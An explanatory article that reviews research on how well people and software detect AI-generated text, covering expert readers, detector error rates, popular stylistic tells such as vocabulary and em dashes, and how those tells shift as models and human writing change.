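Some people are very good at telling machine text from human text, and the best evidence about them comes from a small, careful experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. The experiment used 300 non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers had a model write a counterpart to each of these articles with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not go by the subject. The readers labelled each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision, without being told which of their answers were right.

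Russell and colleagues began with five readers. Four of them never used language models or used them only for things other than writing, and they did about as well as chance. The fifth edited machine text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's, and all four did about as well as that reader. Five such scores are hard to explain as flukes or rare gifts.

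On the first batch, which used GPT-4o, the four non-experts had an average hit rate of 56.7%, and the five experts (the paper's term for the practised readers) averaged 92.7%. The paper's table gives false-alarm rates of 51.7% for non-experts and 4.0% for experts, while its text gives 52.5% and 3.3%. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, so the text is probably right about them, but the difference is too small to matter. The non-experts called human articles AI almost as often as they called AI articles AI, yet they were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39.

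Only the experts read the other four batches, which included articles from two newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and some that the researchers had reworked to make them harder to recognise. Across all 300 articles, individual experts on average caught about 87% of the machine-written ones and mistook about 6% of the human-written ones for machine text. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

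Voting helps because readers make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. Real readers' errors are never wholly unrelated, but these experts watched for different things. One noticed that the models kept inventing people named Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third looked at how an article flowed from one point to the next. The majority was wrong only once, about an o1-pro article, and the three experts who misjudged it were the ones who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure.

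The experts and non-experts looked at many of the same features but drew different conclusions. The non-experts treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew particular words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts thought that people were more likely than machines to write grammatically correct sentences, while the experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. The non-experts also attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI, which produced many false alarms because professional journalism is often neutral.

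Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. The experts disagreed with the popular rule that dashes are a sign of AI. Russell and colleagues' summary of the clues lists an absence of dashes as typical of AI, and one expert cited an article's mix of dashes, brackets and quotation marks as evidence of a human writer. Vocabulary could also mislead the experts, who had often seen "delve" or "crucial" in the human articles they mistook for AI.

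Practice with one model's habits carries over only partly to other models. Annotator 3, one of five experts, had hit rates of 86.7% to 100% in the first three batches but recognised only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles. This reader had begun to treat informality, such as contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", as a sign of human writing, and o1-pro often used contractions and colloquial phrases. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in 66.7% of the explanations for this batch and in none for the previous two. The other four experts still recognised at least 90% of the o1-pro articles. Annotator 2, who relied heavily on a list of AI words and had never used Claude, had more trouble with Claude's articles, missing 20% of them and wrongly labelling 30% of the human articles as machine-written.

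The experiment had only nine readers, too few to show how common this skill is among people who use chatbots for writing. All the articles were in American English, and professionals had written and proofread the human ones, so the results may not hold for student essays, social media or text in other languages. The newest model tested was o1-pro, from late 2024, so later models may give different results. The readers were also paid to read closely and explain their judgments, which people don't usually do.

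### Software

Many people also believe that AI detectors do not work. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The writer was later cleared of misconduct.

Good evidence supports the belief that detectors fail, and most of it dates from the months after ChatGPT appeared. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors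 flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

The cause seems to be perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. A model writes by choosing probable words, so its output tends to have low perplexity, and many detectors of the time treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also makes their text predictable. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 56.7%. Among scientific papers submitted before ChatGPT's release, they also found that abstracts had lower perplexity when the authors were based in countries where English is not the native language.

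Those error rates were too high for a teacher to rely on the detectors. Suppose that 20 of 100 essays from non-native writers were machine text. Even if the average detector in the study had caught all 20, it would also have flagged about 49 honest students, so fewer than three in ten accusations would have been right.

The study came with cautions that people tend to drop when they repeat the finding. Its samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Two later papers suggest that detectors have improved greatly since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago researchers who declare no conflicts of interest, tested three commercial detectors and one older open-source program. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés,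 and had four models write matching ones.

A detector gives each text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed machine text. Jabarian and Imas first chose the threshold that suited each detector best in each genre. At those thresholds, the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages in any genre, and none of those from novels or résumés. Its commercial rivals GPTZero and OriginalityAI stayed below 2.5%. No commercial detector missed more than 7% of any model's passages in any genre. The open-source program wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

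Choosing thresholds on the same texts used for testing makes a detector look better than it is. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and GPTZero flagged 0.7%, but OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The companies may also have trained their detectors on some of the human passages, since those came from public collections.

By late 2026, people no longer needed a specialised detector to identify machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access or examples to learn from. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts,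 as did the latest version of Pangram, a specialised detector. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none.

Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple prompt to detect AI text, and it recognised 56.7% of the o1-pro articles in their study. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a smaller sample that also included texts with human ideas in AI wording. Accuracy in judging whether the wording was AI-generated rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Models that do better on general tests of ability also do better at detecting AI text, so detection has been improving along with the writing.

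One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram, and another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Three others ran the experiment with practised readers. These ties are a reason to want replications, though the results are not especially favourable to Pangram. According to the paper, checking 1,000 documents costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model that did about as well. Jabarian and Imas, with no declared ties, had also found very low error rates for Pangram.

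The documents came from public collections, so the models could have seen some of them in training. To check, the researchers tested the models on 200 stories published after their training ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. News was a little harder, with the general models disagreeing with Pangram on 0.5% to 5% of the recent articles it had labelled human. Nobody had independently established who wrote those articles, so Pangram may have been wrong about some of them.

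The table applies the formula from the email example to several of these results, assuming that 20 of every 100 texts are machine text. A judge who accused people at random would be right in 20% of those accusations.

| Who or what judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accusations that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, news and features (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 22% |
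| Readers of altered LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% | 32% |
| Readers of answers about the retina | 70% | 3.8% | 82% |
| Individual experts, news and features (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 4.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mixed English texts (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The rows come from different texts and tests, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between the first and last rows is large.

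### Is "detectors do not work" out of date?

Some software can recognise English passages of a few hundred words that a machine wrote from start to finish. The claim that no software can do this was true in 2023 but is out of date in late 2026, as is the belief that the word "delve" is a sign of machine text, which was true of an old version of ChatGPT. How much to trust a detector still depends on which one it is. The open-source program in the Chicago test was roughly as bad as the tools that Liang and colleagues had studied, so a person who tries a free detector of that kind and decides that it is useless is right.

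It is less certain that the bias against non-native writers has gone. If the test texts included many by non-native writers, the low overall false-alarm rates make a bias as large as the one in 2023 unlikely. But the main results in the two later papers do not separate writers by first language, and Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-alarm figures because they suspected that some were machine translations. A university with many international students would want any detector tested on essays by such students before relying on it, and the existing evidence does not include such a test.

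Text that a person and a model produced together is harder to classify. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the wording, the best general models correctly attributed the wording to AI only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of these errors depend on how AI prose is defined. The researchers counted a text as AI prose however lightly a model had edited it, and in one collection the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain amount. A person accused on the basis of such a score might reasonably say that they wrote the text themselves.

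The number of false accusations also depends on how many texts an institution checks. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays a year with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of them will accuse 50 students. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it will accuse one. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution decide what false-alarm rate it can tolerate, then set the threshold to stay below that rate and see how much machine text the detector still catches. In their test, Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the machine text.

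The woman's email is hard for all these judges to classify. It is short, and detectors make more mistakes on very short texts. GPTZero missed 5% of Claude Opus 4's product reviews overall, but 12% of those under 50 words. Her colleague may also have written a draft and had a chatbot tidy it, and even the best models do worst on that kind of text. She would do better to ask him than to rely on any of these judges.

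## Which popular signs are right, and which mislead?

Software can tell machine text from human text in passages where ordinary readers can't, so the two must differ in ways that readers miss or misread. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) studied which signs people rely on, and whether those signs work, in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They collected online profiles in which Airbnb hosts, members of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job site Guru described themselves, and trained language models on tens of thousands of them to generate new ones. In three main experiments, 4,000 people each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-generated, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Three smaller follow-up experiments brought the totals to 4,600 people and 7,600 profiles.

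### Readers who agree and are wrong

The participants judged 52.2% of the Airbnb profiles correctly, 51 to 52% of the dating profiles and 50 to 51% of the freelancers' profiles. Neither a bonus nor feedback improved their accuracy. In the dating experiment, half the participants were offered $3 on top of their $1.40 fee if they got at least 9 of 12 profiles right. They scored 51.6%, and the others scored 51.4%. In the freelancer experiment, half the participants learned after every rating whether they had been right. They scored 51.2% and the others 50.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

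The researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of a machine, so 46.2% of ratings counted as suspicious, but an analysis using the full scale gave similar results. Participants spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile, perhaps about as long as people spend on a stranger's profile in real life.

The ratings were not random, though. Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, with a kappa of 0.07. Kappa is the usual measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Given how often participants suspected a machine, two people guessing at random would reach the same verdict on about 50% of profiles, while the participants did so on about 54%. The difference is small, but across tens of thousands of ratings it is very unlikely to be luck.

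The readers agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, but they were no more accurate than if they had guessed. Guessing alone would not have produced that agreement, and if they had shared only good rules, they would have been right more often. So they must have shared some rules that were wrong often enough to cancel out any good ones. With a kappa this low, shared rules account for only a small part of the ratings, and the rest must have come from personal rules or guesswork.

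### The signs that readers used

Halfway through the study, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgements. Participants mentioned content in 40% of the explanations, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Many took references to family or life experience as proof of a human writer. They associated a warm tone with a person and a monotonous one with a machine. Some attributed grammatical mistakes to a bad program, and others to human error.

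People often misreport their reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also inferred readers' rules from their ratings. They measured about 180 features of the profiles and narrowed them to 15. Software could not reliably spot nonsense, repetition or grammatical mistakes, so 1,300 other people labelled the profiles for these without being asked who wrote them. The researchers then fitted two statistical models to the same features, one to predict whether readers would suspect a machine and one to predict whether a machine had written the profile.

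The table gives the main results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the sign raised the odds of suspicion, or of machine text, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered them.

| Sign in the profile | Readers' suspicion | Actual machine text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Valid |
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Valid |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Valid |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1.05 | 0.85 | Misleading |
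| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Misleading |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Misleading |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Misleading |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | No information |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | No information |

Rare word pairs made readers suspicious, but they were the strongest evidence of a human writer in the table, which fits models' tendency to choose probable words. Contractions slightly reassured readers, although the models used them more than people did. Repetition was the best sign of a machine, while words about family did not indicate whether a person or a machine was writing, yet they lowered suspicion about as much as repetition raised it.

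Jakesch and colleagues then tested how well readers could have done using only the valid signs. Their rule classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of the people who labelled it had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. Part of that gain may come from combining judgments, since the rule used two or three people's labels and each participant judged alone. The rule still misclassified about four profiles in ten, so readers who ignored the misleading signs would have done better but still made many mistakes.

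The follow-up experiments tested whether someone could exploit readers' shared rules. The researchers built programs that predicted, somewhat better than chance, which profiles readers would take for human. They had the models write many new profiles and kept those the programs rated most human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. For freelancers' profiles the share reached 71%. The increase came from selecting profiles that matched what readers already believed about people, not from any improvement in the models' writing.

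### Why the list has dated

Jakesch and colleagues submitted the paper in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Their profiles came from GPT-2 and a smaller version of GPT-3, which they had trained to imitate real profiles. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot changes its style.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, blogs, academic writing, podcasts and film scripts. Six models read the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style, which the researchers compared with the second passage. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of them "base" models and two "instruction-tuned" models that had been trained further. On 66 features of grammar and style, the base models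 stayed close to human writing, and the instruction-tuned ones did not. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

This may explain part of Jakesch and colleagues' result. Their models were similar to base models and had been trained on the kind of text they were imitating, so the profiles they wrote probably contained fewer signs than a chatbot's would. The general finding that people rely on unreliable signs has held up better than the specific list. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) reports an experiment with advice about diabetes and back pain, which found little evidence that people could tell machine text from human text. Neither a short training nor having the condition made a difference. The reasons readers gave for their judgments were again unreliable, more so for diabetes than for back pain.

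### Vocabulary

The popular belief that chatbots have favourite words is correct. In Reinhart and colleagues' texts, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and 23% of its texts contained "tapestry". *Prospect* was therefore right to list "tapestry", at least for GPT-4o. The two GPT-4o models and the tuned Llama models also shared some favourites, such as "palpable". People use these words too, mostly in fiction, and Reinhart and colleagues think they stand out because chatbots also put them in news reports and academic prose.

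The belief that long words are a sign of machine writing misled the readers of Jakesch and colleagues' profiles, but it fits some newer models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that several newer open models used longer words than people in every kind of text it examined, from conversation to academic writing. Even so, long words don't prove that a particular text was written by a machine, because many people use them too.

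Lexical richness, meaning how varied a text's vocabulary is, seems to be a more durable sign. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to recognise machine text from 284 features, using 30 models and ten kinds of writing. Removing the three features that measured richness cut the program's score from 83% to 69%, while removing any other group of features lowered it by less than two points. On kinds of text that were not in its training data, with machine versions by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the program scored 81% with all 284 features and 89% with the three richness measures alone. The other 281 features made it worse on this text because many were true only of particular models or genres.

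Most of the 30 models were old, so the result needs to be repeated on newer ones. It is also hard for readers to use, because nobody can judge by eye whether 40% or 45% of the words on a page are distinct, and researchers disagree about whether people or models use more varied words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger stock of words and phrases than models do, while Reinhart and colleagues cite research that found chatbots' vocabulary more varied.

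*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* also counted repeated phrases. Its models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, and the phrase appeared 870 times in its large collection of human text. This seems to confirm repetition across many texts as a sign of machine writing, whereas the people who labelled profiles for Jakesch and colleagues noticed repetition within a single profile. If a model uses the same stock phrase once in each of a thousand essays, only someone who reads many of them can see the repetition, which may be why practised readers notice it.

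### Sentence patterns

Chatbots build sentences differently from people, although most popular lists leave this out. In Reinhart and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she paused, looking at the door", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate, and the passive without an agent ("the window was broken") at about half the human rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found more participial clauses and nominalisations in nearly every combination of model and genre it tested, so these two signs hold across models and genres better than most. They are hard to spot without some knowledge of grammar.

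Readers have also noticed the phrase "rather than" on their own. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), who had grown tired of the phrase as reviewers, measured its use in research papers on language technology. It appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, about seven times as often. They also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Every paper by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol contained the phrase, as did nearly every paper by three recent Claude models. GPT-4o used it no more often than human-written papers from 2019 did.

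Phrases of the form "X, not Y" became more common, but "instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer over the same period. A reader who treats every contrast as a sign of machine writing will therefore wrongly accuse many people of using AI.

What a writer rejects with "rather than" may be a better sign of machine writing than the phrase itself. Some uses play down the writer's own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". The researchers had two AI models classify samples of the phrase, and the models found no such uses among 90 from 2019 and 19 among 67 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The samples are small, but a rule about how writers use a phrase is likely to be more accurate than a rule that bans it, though harder to explain in a social media post.

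### Grammar

Many people now treat flawless grammar as a sign of AI. In 2022, most readers in a study by Jakesch and colleagues leaned slightly the other way and took mistakes as a sign of a machine. The current belief is right about the direction, because people make more mistakes. Labellers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human-written profiles and 14.8% of the machine-written ones.

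Clean grammar is nevertheless almost useless as a sign of machine text. About 80% of the human profiles had no grammatical problems, compared with 85% of the machine profiles, so a clean profile raised the odds that a machine wrote it by a factor of only 1.06. Modern chatbots make fewer mistakes than GPT-2 did, but even if every machine profile were perfect, the factor would be only 1.24, because most people's short profiles are clean too. In a newspaper, where editors correct everyone's grammar, it would be close to 1.

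A mistake is much stronger evidence of who wrote a text than the absence of mistakes, which is what the popular rule relies on. If chatbots never made mistakes, a single one would prove that a person had written the text, or at least changed it. But mistakes stop being reliable evidence as soon as people start asking chatbots to add a few.

### Tone

Readers can hold opposite beliefs about which tone suggests AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont and collected 11,882 notices that editors of the English Wikipedia had placed on pages they thought contained machine text. The students took neutral, unemotional prose as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiastic, promotional prose.

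Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting. Gushing stands out in an encyclopedia article, which should be neutral, and a flat tone stands out where readers expect a personal voice. Three editors placed about 70% of the notices, and the study did not check whether the suspicions were correct, so it is evidence about how people reason but cannot show which group was right.

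Both could be right about some texts, because models differ in tone. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to name the company behind a machine text and explain the choice, then pooled the explanations into a profile of each company's style. In these profiles, Google's Gemini uses many dramatic adjectives and intensifiers, Anthropic's Claude keeps a balanced stance in news reports, and OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms. The models' explanations are weaker evidence than a count of these features would be, but the models named the right company for nearly all the texts from these three.

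Treating a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing would flag some of Claude's news reports and miss Gemini's. It would also flag much ordinary journalism, as untrained readers found in Russell and colleagues' experiment.

### Personal detail

Jakesch and colleagues' readers took first-person pronouns as a sign of human writing, but the pronouns did not help them tell human profiles from generated ones, probably because people and models both use "I" in profiles. The sign has some value in other kinds of writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with language models than in essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for only minimal edits to existing essays, models reduced pronouns by 31 to 56%. Human editors changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%.

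An essay with no "I" in it is a little more likely to have been written or edited by a chatbot. It is riskier to infer that an essay with "I" in it was written by a person, because a chatbot will invent personal details when asked for, say, a story about a grandmother's kitchen.

Specific facts may be better evidence of a human writer than warm memories. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more dates in human scientific prose than in models' prose, and models often removed dates when asked to improve a text. The models in Desai and colleagues' study likewise cited precise factual and technical detail as a sign that a person had the ideas. But they also described Claude's opinion pieces as dense with accurate detail, and Gemini's news as full of invented sources and quotations. Readers therefore learn little from the presence of detail and more from looking a detail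 up, which is useful whoever wrote the text.

### The dash again

How often a model uses em dashes can depend on its instructions. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tested detection on social media posts about disasters, had models write 3,000 posts with an emotional framing and 3,000 without one. The dash appeared in 21.3% of the emotional posts and 0.3% of the others, compared with 0.8% and 1.2% in two sets of posts by people. The dash was therefore a fairly good sign of machine writing in the emotional posts, but slightly misleading in the others, where it was rarer than in the human posts.

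The LuxeGen podcasters refined the rule by saying that the suspicious dash is the one without spaces, but whether this holds also depends on the model. In Desai and colleagues' study, AI models recognised Claude's news writing partly by the spaces around its dashes.

Software can remove em dashes from a text. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) compared biomedical abstracts across databases and found that the em dash survived in 96.4% of eligible abstracts in Crossref but only 1.0% in PubMed. A reader who judged by the dashes in PubMed would conclude that medical researchers hardly use chatbots, though *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in the mark in medical preprints, which are papers posted before journal review.

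### True on average, useless for one text

Repetition was the best sign of a machine in Jakesch and colleagues' table, but it would have been little help to someone judging a single profile. Labellers called 12.7% of the machine profiles repetitive and 7.1% of the human ones. With 7,000 profiles, the researchers could be sure that this difference was real. But a reader who called every repetitive profile machine-written, and every other one human, would have been right only 52.8% of the time, because nearly nine in ten machine profiles were not repetitive.

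The same sign would work well on a large batch. If a reader had 200 profiles, all written by a machine or all by people, about 25 should be repetitive if a machine wrote them and about 14 if people did. Chance will move these numbers by four or five either way, so a reader who draws the line at 19 or 20 will be right about nine times in ten. Averages over many texts are reliable because chance differences between individual texts cancel out, which can't happen when a reader has only one text.

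An overused phrase is better evidence of machine writing in a long text than in a short one. GPT-6 Sol uses "rather than" about twice per thousand words, so the phrase would appear about 12 times in one of its research papers, while the average paper from 2019 had fewer than one. That many uses would be strong evidence that a machine wrote the paper, but a single use would not, since 36% of the 2019 papers had at least one. At the same rate, only about a quarter of its 150-word emails would contain the phrase.

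Software does so well because it combines many signs. Reinhart and colleagues trained programs to separate human text from one model's output using all 66 features, and the programs were typically right 93 to 98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts. No single feature came near that. The programs did much worse on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, so the accuracy of even 66 combined signs depends on the model and the genre. A similar combination in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* was much weaker. Given an original text and one that a model had worked on, it would correctly tell which was which about 65% of the time.

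People can also combine signs, as a popular checklist encourages them to do. If ten independent signs each multiplied the odds that a text was machine-written by 1.5, finding all ten would multiply the odds by about 58. But the signs on most checklists are far from independent. Formal writers tend to use longer words, more nouns, and fewer contractions and pronouns, whether or not they use a chatbot. Someone who finds a dash, a long word and a stiff tone in a colleague's email may therefore mistake one fact, that the colleague writes formally, for three pieces of evidence.

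## How long does a sign stay useful?

Checklists also go out of date. In August, the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026), in *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, named "genuinely" as a word that chatbots, including Claude, seemed to overuse. She warned that a giveaway might stop working within a few months. For one model, "genuinely" stopped working as a giveaway in about a month. At the end of September, Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its replacement, Claude Opus 5.5.

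A sign is useful only while it appears more often in machine text than in human text. That gap can close when developers change the model or when people pick up its habits. Once a sign is well known, writers also start deleting it, whether or not they used a chatbot.

### Developers change the model

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of model versions. Druck and two colleagues at Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. They called a word, phrase or pattern a "tell" if it appeared at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones and was common enough to count reliably.

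OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. It also used a set of well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people. Anyone who judged these articles by the most famous signs would therefore have tended to suspect the people more than Astra.

Astra had many other habits. It used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did, which fits what Zamaraeva and colleagues saw in research papers by recent OpenAI models. Druck counted about 3,700 tells in its writing, slightly more than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the two models' combined tells, 45% appeared in both, so someone who had memorised all of Sol's would already know roughly six in ten of Astra's.

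The changes can be specific to particular phrases. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

Signs also differ between companies. Druck found that 65% of signs belonged to only one family of models. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a ... and more like" about 105 times as often as people, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, at 2.92 per thousand words. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 used 0.015 per thousand.

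Research like this also advertises the agency, though Graphite has published its data. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to sound like a person or avoid known signs, so the figures describe the models' default writing. Druck told Franzen that developers probably target well-known signs on purpose, but called this a guess.

Academic work supports the main point about dashes. GPT-4.1 used the most dashes of the twelve models Freeburg tested, but the later GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 per thousand words, less than half the human average. Freeburg thinks OpenAI could easily reduce the habit once people had named it. Users' instructions also affect the rate. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without Markdown, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 9.09 dashes per thousand words to 0.19. In a second test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per thousand words after being explicitly asked for none,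 which supports the early ChatGPT users who complained about this.

In the summer of 2026, *The Economist* gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its articles and asked them to write their own versions without using the web (quoted in Gruber, 2026). In the resulting collection of 1.2 million words, only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than any other writer in the study. The magazine suggested looking for sparse punctuation instead, because the models used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any brackets.

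The new sign, sparse punctuation, may partly come from the set-up. The magazine attributes it partly to the models' failure to quote experts, but a model given only a summary and no web access has no real quotations to use. The magazine's finding about Claude's dashes was also soon out of date for Opus 5.5.

Public writing changes later than the models do. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Dashes between words stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per thousand words for more than four decades, then jumped from 1.21 in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues treat the jump as provisional because it rests on one year's papers, but it is consistent with authors using older models and publishing months later. Readers of such papers will keep seeing support for the dash rule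 after it no longer fits the newest models.

### People pick up the model's habits

Readers now see a lot of machine text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English web pages for the Pew Research Center. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. In these newer pages, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though it remained rare.

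Machine pages could account for the whole rise in dashes, so we can't conclude from these figures that people write differently. If a third of recent pages are machine text and the rest still average 5.8 dashes per 10,000 words, the machine pages would need to average about 22 to produce the overall rate. Several of Freeburg's models use more than that.

Unscripted speech is better evidence, since nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classed as spontaneous (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024, since extended). For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they combined data on other words with a similar history to estimate how often it would have been used without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above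 that estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but in sports podcasts it was slightly below.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two possible words for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. So people do copy a chatbot's vocabulary for at least a few minutes, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

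Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker pattern in 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became rarer, but only five of the increases and two of the decreases were statistically significant. They leave open whether chatbots caused the change or the language was already changing in that direction.

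Whole styles may be converging as well. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) measured how much texts differed from one another in complexity. After ChatGPT's release, the differences shrank in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The abstracts had already been converging, but did so nearly three times as fast afterwards. A growing share of machine text predicted the decline on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The researchers suggest that reporters may be imitating a style they read elsewhere, but they did not test this.

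Much of the convergence probably comes from people editing with models. When Sourati and colleagues had three models polish texts written before ChatGPT, the variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50%, while the meaning stayed almost the same. Software that guessed authors' personal characteristics from their writing also became six percentage points less accurate on average, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study. A reader who knows a colleague's style would lose some of the same clues.

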